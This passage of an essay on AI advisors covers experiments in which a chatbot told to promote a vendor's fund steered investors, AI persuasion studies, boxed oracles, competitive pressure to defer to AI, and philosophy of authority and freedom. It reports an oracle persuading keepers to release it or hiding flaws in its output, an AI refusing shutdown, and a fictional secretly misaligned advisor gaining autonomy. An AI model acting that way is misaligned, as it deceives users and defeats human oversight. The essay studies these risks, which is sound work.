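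A recommendation that seems slightly off may come from a wrong guess about the user or from a hidden commission, and the user can't tell which. If the AI has guessed wrong, she should tell it more about herself. But if it is biased, the same details would show it how well she could do alone, and therefore how little it needs to offer her.

### Experiments on steering

Greubel and colleagues tested a chatbot with a vendor's aim in an online experiment in April and May 2026. It had 3,700 participants, some of whom played advisors or banks. The investors first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. An investor who puts in 40 units a period does better with the first provider,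 and one who puts in 100 does better with the second, however the market moves. So one provider was worse for each investor, but she had to do some arithmetic to see which.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The experimenters gave it the fees, the amount invested, and an instruction to promote one provider, which they picked at random. In a separate test with a neutral instruction, it identified the better provider 99% of the time, so it did not promote bad funds out of ignorance. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with advice.

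| Advisor | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human working in financial advice | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. The human professionals advised only 200 investors, and their results with the worse fund did not differ significantly from the chatbot's.

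Being good at the task gave little protection. Among investors who had invested enough for the second provider to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Investors steered to the worse fund were nearly as satisfied with the advice as those steered to the better one (3.75 versus 4.08 out of 5).

The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that someone playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but knowing this made no measurable difference. They did not know which provider earned the bonus, so even a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct. A warning that named the favoured fund might work better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling sponsored products did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

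The man with the travel advisor should be easier to steer than the people in the experiment, because he gets something better than he would have chosen, while they were pushed below their own baseline. But the stakes in the experiment were tiny. For someone investing 100 units, the better fund paid only about 2% more, and participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee. They also chose only once, so they couldn't learn from the result. People choosing a real pension may check more carefully, although small differences in fees are easy to miss there too.

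Greubel and colleagues looked for reasons why the chatbot did better than people. The best candidate was the persuasiveness of its messages, as rated by another AI model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

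In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

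Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the shift in attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but someone who consults an advisor every day hears from it again long before the effect fades, and can complete a purchase or donation within minutes. The participants had not asked for advice and were talking to an unfamiliar AI, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an advisor someone has relied on for years.

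Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies supplying the models could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Equal access would not prevent this, because everyone's advisor would have the same bias.

### Confining an advisor to answers

Some researchers have hoped to make a very capable AI safe by making it an oracle, a system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

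In his later paper, Armstrong gives two good reasons to try it anyway. A sealed machine without limbs or a factory has fewer ways to escape, and people can agree more easily on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that runs the world, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

The main objection is that people act on the answers. Armstrong lists three ways an oracle could affect the world outside its box: it could persuade its keepers to release it, supply a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy "that we dare not turn it off". For the first, he cites role-plays in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI. Yudkowsky persuaded three out of five gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to win $10 by refusing. Five games between humans are weak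 evidence about machines, but they do show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded through text alone.

Armstrong proposes, among other measures, limiting what an oracle can say, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Hackenburg and colleagues' results give this some support, since making the AI's messages shorter and slower reduced its effect by about 4 points. But the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as the trained debaters. Armstrong also acknowledges that a restricted oracle can still steer people through the content of its answers. If a user already trusts the advisor, a yes or no is enough to steer their choice between two funds.

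Nick Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to that part of the book, he argues that an oracle may be useful even if its goals differ from ours, and that people may misuse one that works as intended. A chatbot that promotes a bank's expensive fund would be an example of such misuse. The guide also quotes Yudkowsky's objection to the idea that a system that only answers questions needs no goals. He thinks it needs goals to decide what to investigate and which of many possible answers to give.

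The guide also identifies a problem with asking an AI to describe a plan's results before anyone approves the plan. The future is so complicated that the description has to leave most of it out, and the AI chooses what to include. The travel advisor makes this kind of choice when it leaves out the cottage. Limiting the advisor to answering questions is still worthwhile, because then it can't book the cruise by itself. But this only preserves the man's veto, which guarantees him no more than his baseline.

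### Whether anyone would notice

The obvious reply is that customers would discover steering by comparing advisors or looking at their records, and the biased advisors would lose business.

A second advisor can help. If a rival recommends the city break, worth 75, the first advisor has to offer at least as much, and the steering margin shrinks from 50 points to 25. This works only if the man recognises that the city break is better and the rival doesn't favour the same resort. Armstrong similarly suggests putting the same question to several oracles without letting them communicate, since a lie works only if they all tell the same one. He adds that the oracles should be quite different. Two travel advisors that earn commission from the same resort could give the same bad advice without communicating.

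An advisor's track record helps an auditor only if it compares the advice with the best option available. If it compares the advice with what customers would have done alone, it will show 55 against 50 every time, and the advisor will look excellent. Armstrong proposes testing a random sample of answers, chosen only after the system has answered, because a system that can tell which questions are tests may answer those differently. If an advisor steers customers in one answer out of 100, a random check of 300 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

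Pooled records are especially useful for detecting a vendor's aim. A regulator with 10,000 holiday recommendations can see that half of them lead to the same resort, a pattern that a man who takes one holiday a year would miss. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms record each recommendation and the alternatives they considered. They would also bar firms from recommending a product if an equivalent one always pays at least as much, unless something about the client reverses the ranking. They propose treating low customer satisfaction as another warning sign, although the gap of only a third of a point in their experiment suggests it would be a weak one.

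Such checks require someone who can work out the right answer. Armstrong's test uses only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time. It could include a question about fund fees, but not a choice between two careers.

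## When firms and governments cannot afford to refuse

The man with the travel advisor can still take the holiday he would have planned himself, whatever his neighbours do, but the results of a company's own plans depend on what its competitors do. If the competitors follow an AI's advice and the company's directors don't, the competitors can undercut them, and decisions that made a decent profit last year may lose money this year. The directors still have the right to refuse the advice, but refusing now leaves them worse off than it used to.

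Firms and governments have more trouble refusing good advice than individuals do, which is the main reason to think that dependence on it becomes a catastrophic risk only at the scale of institutions. A person who takes the earring off has a slightly worse day. If she keeps it on, she mostly harms herself, and she can still see what she is missing by looking at people without earrings. A bank or a ministry makes decisions for millions of people who never chose its advisor, and its leaders may lose customers, an election or a war if they refuse good advice. Once all their rivals have advisors too, they have no unaided institution to compare themselves with.

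The problem probably extends beyond firms and governments. Individuals also compete for jobs and university places, and if 100 million voters take their opinions from one chatbot, its maker has a great deal of political influence. But a person can usually accept a worse result and carry on, while a company that keeps accepting worse results eventually goes out of business.

### Two ferry companies

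Suppose two ferry companies compete on the same crossing. Each company's directors can set fares, timetables and staffing themselves, or they can approve whatever an AI advisor recommends. The table shows what one company is worth to its owners each year, in millions of pounds, after a deduction for the control the owners lose if the directors defer to the advisor.

| | Rival's directors use their own judgement | Rival's directors defer |
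|---|---|---|
| Directors use their own judgement | 10 | 5 |
| Directors defer | 14 | 9 |

If the rival's directors use their own judgement, deferring earns the owners 14 instead of 10. If the rival's directors defer, deferring earns the owners 9 instead of 5. Deferring is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the rival's directors face the same figures. Both companies end up with 9, although both would have had 10 if neither had deferred. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without any director being lazy or deceived, because refusing to defer would have cost each company's shareholders money.

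Whether the companies face a dilemma depends on how much their owners value control. Suppose each company's owners would pay 4 to keep their directors in charge. Before subtracting that 4, a company's profit is then 18 if it defers alone and 13 if both defer. If both follow the advice, each company's profit rises by 3, from 10 to 13, but its owners lose control that they value at 4.

With these profits, the dilemma exists only if the owners value control at between 3 and 8. If they valued it at only 2, they would have 11 each after both companies deferred, which is more than they had before anyone had an advisor. If they valued it at 9, they would never gain by deferring, since even a company that deferred alone would be worth 9 to them instead of 10.

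Anyone who argues that competition will push people into giving up control they would rather keep has to show two things. The first is that people value control more than what they gain when everyone follows the AI's advice. The second is that they value it less than what one of them gains by following the advice while the others don't.

The owners' valuation also leaves out everyone else. The islanders who depend on the ferry may care a lot about whether a person can still decide to run a late boat for a funeral. If the owners value control at 1, they are happy with the 12 they get when both companies defer, whatever the islanders would prefer. But the islanders may also get cheaper tickets.

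Governments can face the same choice with more at stake. If one army's AI can compare a thousand plans in a minute, the other side's generals may not have a week to discuss one, and they could lose a war by refusing to use AI. But only a few governments matter in most such contests, which should make it easier for them to agree on limits.

The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) contains a real example of this reasoning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on 22 July 2025 that financial firms had adopted AI sooner than he expected. He recalled someone explaining that without it "the risk is that we don't continue to exist as a business", because a bank that used AI for everything would beat them. He also described schools that banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release and reversed course by mid-January, partly because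 they feared not being globally competitive.

These are second-hand stories from a man who sells the product. They are also about adopting AI, which doesn't require letting it make every decision. A bank can use AI to detect fraud without letting it decide whom to lend to. Still, the stories suggest that some leaders already think they can't risk refusing AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) examines this kind of pressure across a whole society. It starts from the idea that companies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed them. If AI can do the work, that need disappears.

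Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and later replace the managers who make decisions. People lose their wages and the power to disrupt anything by going on strike.

AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, a culture that persuaded its members to stop working or eating would have died out with them. A culture that AI systems produce and spread could survive without healthy, productive people, so it could drift in directions that are bad for people.

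A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative, but it would have much less reason to care what they think if most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits. AI may also give the government more influence over citizens' opinions, which makes it harder for them to organise. Politicians may turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

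Losses in one area make losses in others harder to repair. Unemployed citizens have less leverage to get the government to protect their incomes, and a public that gets its opinions from AI may not ask for that protection.

This can happen without any AI seeking power, through ordinary choices: a manager picks the cheaper supplier, a viewer picks the funnier programme, and a minister picks the better draft. The AI systems may do exactly what their users asked. *Position* therefore concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Because the disempowerment would be global and permanent, Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

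The argument about the state has a partial precedent in countries whose rulers depend on oil exports for money and give their citizens little say. But Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, so the source of a government's money doesn't fully determine how it behaves. The step to extinction is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires even the people at the top to lose power, and they have the most reason to prevent that and the best means of doing so.

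### Teams of people and AI

The process could begin long before any AI runs a company by itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, suggest that people will first have to compete with other people who use AI. Suppose one charity's staff write their own appeals, while another's staff send out twenty AI drafts a day, almost unchanged. If the second charity raises more money, the first has to copy it or shrink. Although a person still sends every appeal, the appeals may gradually stop expressing what the staff at either charity care about.

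Sharma and colleagues consider such a team disempowered only if its members have false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. Deferring to the AI or losing a skill is not enough. In one of their examples, a woman who values a forest wants to object to a plan to clear it but has no time, so she asks an AI to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though her views have not changed.

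A planning office that receives 5,000 such comments no longer learns what 5,000 people think. If its officials then ask one AI to summarise the comments and another to draft the decision, AI systems will have done most of the deciding, even though people signed everything.

This link makes the larger thesis easier to believe because it starts with something ordinary, but it is still a conjecture. Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, which cannot show whether teams that rely heavily on AI beat their competitors or produce work that expresses different values. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their study is not independent support for the thesis.

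### Leaders who cannot follow the advice

At the same Federal Reserve event, a banker asked Altman what kept him up at night. He named an enemy who gets superintelligence before anybody can defend against it, an AI that refuses to let people turn it off, and models that "kind of accidentally take over the world". He found the last of these harder to imagine. In that scenario, people come to rely on systems that are much smarter than they are and that they can't really understand, without the systems ever rebelling.

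He gave the example of a president who "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either". He then imagined reaching the same point with OpenAI and handing the company over to the model. "That might be the right decision in any individual case," he said, but society would have transferred a large part of its decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people don't fully understand.

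Altman's president is in nearly the same position as the earring's wearer, except that she at least recognised the breakfast she wanted. He can't tell why the recommendation is good, so he can't use his own knowledge to spot the one case in fifty where it isn't.

Altman compared this to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he said, a person and a computer together were better than either alone for two or three months, and then computers became so good that adding a person only made the play worse. The period was much longer than that. Amateurs with ordinary computers won a well-known online tournament in 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat. But Altman had the order of events right, and it matches what Amin and colleagues' model predicts.

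Altman also mentioned evidence to the contrary. He said chess has never been more popular, because people like watching people. He also said ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, yet he would not want to trust his health to it without a human doctor. If enough customers feel the same, a clinic that keeps its doctors in charge may not lose business, and the 5 in the ferry companies' table may be too low for some industries. This preference for human involvement helps less in a war, where the enemy doesn't care who made the decision.

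Scott Alexander returned to the subject in *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others and published in April 2025. In it, a committee of officials and executives oversees the leading American AI company. In the worse of the two endings, the committee's AI advisor is superintelligent and secretly misaligned. Its advice is almost always good, so the committee relies on it more and more and gives it more autonomy, partly for fear of losing to China. The people who still object have little success, and the AI later kills nearly everyone.

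In the other ending, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. American leaders rely on that AI's advice too, and most people end up far better off. Refusing advice therefore saves nobody in either ending. The outcome depends on whether the leaders checked the AI's goals before they came to rely on it. That fits the worry about misaligned advisors better than the gradual disempowerment thesis, in which aligned advisors can also lead people into trouble. The scenario is fiction, so it can show that such a sequence makes sense but not that it is likely.

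Official definitions don't fit Altman's president well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It treats over-reliance, including automation bias and weaker critical thinking, separately as a risk to human autonomy. A president who approves every recommendation hardly fits the first definition, because he could still stop using the AI, and his problem extends beyond one person's autonomy. The first edition, from January 2025, described his situation more directly. It included passive loss of control, which could result from trust in AI systems or from decisions too fast or complex for people to oversee.

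### Would honest advisors prevent it?

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will still own the AI systems. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Duvenaud, pointed out that if the profits go to human owners, people are not poorer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, adds that AI could invest people's money for them, and that governments could tax the AI systems' own earnings at more than 50%.

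The usual reply is that ownership depends on the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed workers. Owners may also have no control over what they own. British officials have collected taxes in the name of the Crown for centuries, and the King can't tell them how to spend the money. Besides, many people own almost nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this and predicts that power will end up with a small group of people, which would leave everyone else without it. It guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though alignment is solved.

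Its most important objection is that the people in charge can ask AI for advice. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If researchers solve alignment, each of these people can ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant where current policies lead. If they learn that they will lose power, they have every reason to change course. They are few enough to negotiate, they have to deal with each other repeatedly, and AI can help them reach an agreement.

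A warning alone would not help the ferry companies, because what they lack is a reason to trust each other, not information. Even if an honest advisor showed both boards the table, each would still do better by deferring.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain an agreement not to defer to the AI. Suppose two boards agree to use their own judgement, and each will defer for good if it catches the other breaking the agreement. A company that cheats gets 14 instead of 10 that year, then 9 instead of 10 in every later year. The agreement holds if the owners value a pound next year at 80p or more today, as most owners do.

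But the boards also have to notice the cheating. If that takes two years, a pound next year must be worth at least 89p to them. If it takes five, it must be worth about 96p, and few investors are that patient. Discovery could take that long, because directors who defer to an AI hold the same meetings and sign the same papers as directors who think. Inspectors would find it harder to count decisions that somebody really made than to count missiles. Honest advisors might help by checking how each side uses its AI without revealing its plans to the other. Their ability to do this reliably matters more than their ability to give a warning.

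A regulator can impose the same rule on competing companies, but governments have no regulator above them. Even well-informed government leaders may fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating. Some may also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and the AI takes over afterwards, and each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse.

The pressure to hand control to an AI depends heavily on whether keeping control sets a firm or government back once or every year. If a company spends 5% of its value on making sure its AI will always obey its owners, and then competes on equal terms, it keeps 95% of its position. If human supervision instead sets the company back another 5% every year, it has about 36% left after twenty years. Critics of the thesis tend to expect a one-off loss, because an aligned AI could run the company at full speed and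 still leave the owners to decide what to do with the profits. Its defenders expect the loss to recur, because each more capable system would need checking again. Nobody can settle this yet, and the answer could differ between a shipping company and an army.

The objection also assumes that the assistant works for the leader who asks. A ministry's AI may work for the ministry, so if a minister asks it how to give Parliament more power over her department, it may give an answer that protects the department. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that leaders would foresee this and insist on advisors that serve them. History gives this reply some support, because English kings noticed that they were losing power, and one of them, Charles I, fought a civil war over it and was executed.

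*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a scenario in which its own objection would fail, though it finds the scenario plausible rather than convincing. About twenty companies and several rival blocs develop AI. Honest advisors are available to buy, but most people prefer ones that play down the long-term risks, and they take warnings from the other side as insults. The people who heed the warnings are reluctant to use AI they distrust, so they gradually fall behind. This should worry anyone who relies on honest advisors for safety, because too few people in the scenario want one.

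A slow process gives people time to react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios underestimate how much people will do so. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that they include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that slows it down. The societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have unions, elections, protests and political movements. People also respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, as well as to what it does.

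This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. But the ferry companies' problem remains, because opposition inside one company or country can leave it with the 5 while its rival gets the 14. Resistance therefore works best when it leads to a rule that covers everyone.

Jedlička doesn't think opposition makes the future safe, either. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most capable AI arrives, and mentions the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, directors convinced that their rivals are about to hand over decisions to AI advisors may do so themselves before the advice is good enough.

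### How officials have used AI advice so far

Public cases from 2025 are much less dramatic than a president who follows ChatGPT-7. In March, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. He had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The answers may have influenced an interview or two, but the records don't show that they decided any policy.

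The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for instance by asking what others had done. Nothing he said suggests that a chatbot changed a decision. Several people criticized him anyway, including the AI researcher Virginia Dignum, who objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out opposition like hers.

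Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write speeches. This can change how a politician argues for a position without changing which position she takes, though the two are hard to separate if she had no position before she asked the AI.

Albania went furthest in giving an AI a formal role. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. The announcement doesn't show that Diella has decided who gets a contract. If it ever does, Albania will have reversed the order followed by the earring's wearers, by giving the advisor an official title before anyone knew whether its advice was better.

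These cases can't show how common deference is, because they include only what politicians admitted, announced or had to disclose. An official's signature on an AI's draft doesn't show how closely the official read it.

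## The view that following better advice is not a loss of control

People who defend the earring take control to mean being able to get what you want. If the advice serves your own goals and you approve of the results when you look back, they think it has given you more power over your life, however often you followed it. They see the wearer in much the same way as a hiker with a guide. A hiker who cannot read a map might hire a guide and follow him at every fork to the summit. Hardly anyone would say that she lost control of her walk, since she wanted to get to the top and probably wouldn't have made it without him.

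### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential modern theory of when one person may rightly direct another. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he described the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Under this thesis, someone has authority over you if you would probably act better on the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working from those reasons yourself. These include reasons you don't know about. For example, a man with an undiagnosed heart condition has a reason to avoid certain drugs, and his doctor's instructions help him act on it.

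Treating a directive as binding means letting it replace your own weighing of the pros and cons, instead of counting it as one more pro or con. McBride's example is a law about which side of the road to drive on. A driver does best if she treats the question as settled.

The earring appears to pass this test, because its advice is always better than what the wearer would have chosen. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out a further condition, that a directive must come from an attempt to weigh the reasons the person already has. The earring meets this condition too, because it has no goals to weigh other than the wearer's. The travel advisor fails it, because it also weighs its maker's commission, which is not one of the man's reasons.

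Raz denied that following an authority means giving up self-reliance, since it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". The hiker used her own judgement to choose her guide. A car dealer who follows an AI's verdict on every engine still uses her judgement, but to assess the AI rather than the engines.

Her judgement about the advisor is only as good as her evidence, though, and Raz later wrote that an authority must be knowable to the people under it. On Kirby's first reading of that passage, they need a reliable belief that the authority meets Raz's conditions, one that a suitably careful inquiry would confirm. The dealer can ask a mechanic to open some engines. A wearer whose deliberate thinking has wasted away can't inquire into anything, so on this reading the earring no longer has authority over her, even if its advice is as good as ever. Kirby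 adds that other parts of Raz's work point the opposite way, and argues that Raz has to choose. His theory needs the belief requirement to protect self-reliance, but if he keeps it, he can't defend a government that promotes what is truly good among citizens who disagree.

Raz's theory is also about orders, which create a duty to obey, and an advisor doesn't give orders. The philosopher Stephen Darwall used this difference to argue against Raz. He imagined following a financial expert's directives about his retirement savings. He would do better that way, but she does not seem to have a right to his obedience. Raz agreed, and replied that she has only epistemic authority, meaning that he should believe her. Once she has told him which fund is best, he knows as much about that question as she does, and he can act on what he knows.

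This view supports the earring's defenders at first. When the wearer learns that bread would be the better breakfast and eats it, nobody has taken control of her. But the earring later moves her muscles with clicks, which don't contain any claim she could believe or doubt. By then it knows more than she does about every movement she makes, and she never catches up.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI's output should replace a person's own reasons, as directives do in Raz's account, or be weighed alongside them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that it should be weighed alongside them, because AI systems are opaque and give no clear sign when they fail. In practice the difference may be small, since a dealer with an accurate enough advisor will follow nearly every recommendation whether she weighs her own reasons or ignores them. But a dealer who weighs them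 has to keep forming opinions, and she would need that habit if the advisor got worse.

### Decisions people have reason to make themselves

Raz accepted authority only over matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for yourself. This requirement, which he called the independence condition, means that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to reach the best decision.

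Kirby connects the condition to Raz's idea of autonomy. Autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world" because they take up projects, commitments and relationships, and so help to determine what is valuable for them. Suppose a girl is choosing between the cello and gymnastics. An advisor can predict which she will be better at. But if she commits to the cello, she will gain reasons to care about it that she doesn't have yet, so part of what would make it the right choice depends on her choosing it. This argument has limits, because plenty of cellists love an instrument their parents picked.

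The earring's early advice, on whether to become a soldier, meets this condition least well, and its later advice about breakfast meets it better. It is harder to say whether the clicks that direct individual muscles meet it. Nobody needs to decide for herself how far to contract her biceps, but whoever controls all of her muscles also decides whether she becomes a soldier. If she applies the condition to one movement at a time, she can properly hand over each one and end up deciding nothing.

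Raz's theory also gives less support than it seems to the idea that endorsement is enough. He thought reasons are facts that hold whatever anybody believes. If a woman has a reason to choose her own husband, she has it even if she would happily leave the choice to an app. Other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if she is about to marry a violent man, she should probably take advice.

A defender might argue that the condition is met because the advisor is not somebody else. Erler and Müller discuss the extended mind thesis, which holds that an object outside the body can become part of a person's mind. For this, the philosopher Andy Clark requires that the person can rely on having the object and normally uses it, endorses what it provides more or less automatically, and can easily get the information when needed. If Theodore always has a moral advisor on his phone and accepts its advice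 without hesitation, its reasoning might count as his own, and he would be deciding for himself. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial. It is also awkward here because, on Clark's conditions, accepting advice without hesitation helps to make the advice Theodore's own thinking, and that kind of acceptance is what people were worried about.

### The earring as a prosthesis

The 2026 essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* takes this view much further. According to the essay, the usual reading relies on the hidden premise that a process kills you if it keeps your behaviour, goals, relationships and judgements but not your original brain tissue.

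The essay's main argument is that the earring is a prosthesis so complete that the wearer's mind has moved into it. The wearers' neocortexes have wasted away, yet they maintain families, fortunes and friendships for decades, so information such as their children's names must still be stored somewhere. Either the story's physiology makes no sense, or the earring now stores and runs what the brain used to. The essay compares this to a computer program that gives the same output as an abacus for every input, which it would consider a real abacus.

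The essay also finds no sign in the story that the wearers' values change. No poet becomes a dentist, and the earring never tells anyone to take heroin or found a cult in its honour. But the story doesn't say that their characters stayed the same either, only that their lives were abnormally successful.

The essay's author compares the earring to stimulants, which the author takes for ADHD. The drugs make it easier to start things the author already wanted to do, and few people would call this a betrayal of one's real self. On this view, the earring also makes it easier for the wearer to pursue her goals without changing them. However, the author can judge the drugs' effects after they wear off, and still endorses them. The earring's wearer can make that judgment only if she takes it off while she can still think for herself.

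In Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", people carry a jewel that learns to mirror every state of their brain. The jewel eventually replaces the brain, usually without trouble. Scott's readers compared the earring to this jewel on the night he published his story. One of them, cousin_it, explained that surgeons can remove the brain once the jewel's predictions of the brain's responses are indistinguishable from perfect.

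The earring could never pass that test, because its purpose is to do better than the brain. A jewel that chooses tea when the brain would have chosen coffee is faulty, but the same mismatch in the earring may be a fault or an improvement, and comparing the earring with the brain won't show which.

This view draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the essay's reading of Parfit, whether a person survives matters less than whether there is psychological continuity, which roughly means that the person's memories, intentions and character carry on from one day to the next. If it makes no difference whether they carry on in a brain or a piece of jewellery, the loss of the neocortex is "medically remarkable but not metaphysically fatal".

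### Winning more games and playing less chess

Several readers replied that the earring can't be a continuation of the wearer, because it makes better decisions than she would. The jewel does what the brain would have done, whereas the earring keeps her goals but replaces the thinking that used to lead from them to her actions. One reader compared this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If he starts copying the moves of Stockfish, a chess engine, he will win more games but "will play less chess".

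The essay's author answered that people who enjoy chess should play it and people who only want to win should use the engine. This is fair, but it leaves open how often people value doing something themselves and how often they only want the result. Most people with a tumour want it gone and don't care who worked out how to remove it. A parent presumably wants more than a well-brought-up child at the end. Another reader found the earring very tempting for real-world tasks but not at all for a favourite video game.

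But making better decisions can't be enough to end a person. A man who gives up drinking at forty makes better decisions than he did at thirty-nine, and his friends may say that he is himself again. So the objection must be about where the improvement comes from. The man improved partly through his own memories and resolutions, while she improves by following the earring, and her own thinking falls out of use. Parfit's followers can reply that the source doesn't matter as long as her memories and character carry on, and neither side can prove the other wrong.

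Scott's question about the brain-eating worm that takes over your goals challenges this reply. He asked for a selfish answer, leaving aside whether the worm would also do more for charity. By the essay's standard, the worm preserves as much of a person as the earring does, so anyone who would accept the earring but not the worm has to explain how they differ. But people also find worms disgusting, and many who would refuse one might hesitate over Egan's jewel, which suggests that part of the example's force comes from disgust.

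### A kind master

Even if the wearer survives, she may not be free. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends an account of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. It holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave may always get what he wants, but only because the master wants him to. Pettit also imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them.

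He uses an argument from Isaiah Berlin against the idea that freedom means getting what you prefer. If it did, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks endorsing the results is enough, because an advisor that changed what its users wanted could get them to endorse almost anything.

It is less clear that an advisor has a master's power. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An advisor can misrepresent an option with words alone. The travel advisor also comes close to removing one when it leaves out the cottage, since Pettit counts some forms of agenda-setting as removal. Honest advice seems harmless by comparison, because Pettit says that an offer you can turn down only adds to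 your options, and the same should be true of an honest recommendation.

The question is then whether the advisor could mislead its user whenever it liked, and what would happen to it if it did. A surgeon could easily kill her patients, but they are not her slaves, because a court would punish her. Pettit accepts laws, social norms and even the fear of being shunned as safeguards, provided they are strong enough for people to look each other in the eye without good reason to be afraid or servile. Nothing like this restrains the earring. Alexander stipulates that it never misleads anybody, but a kind master might never mislead his slaves either, and he would still be their master. If the earring were incapable of misleading people, it would not be a master. The story doesn't settle whether the earring is unable to mislead people or just never does so.

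The company behind a commercial chatbot is easier to see as a master than the chatbot itself, because Pettit requires the dominating party to know about its power. A company knows that it can change its chatbot's instructions overnight, but it is far from obvious that a chatbot knows about any power it has.

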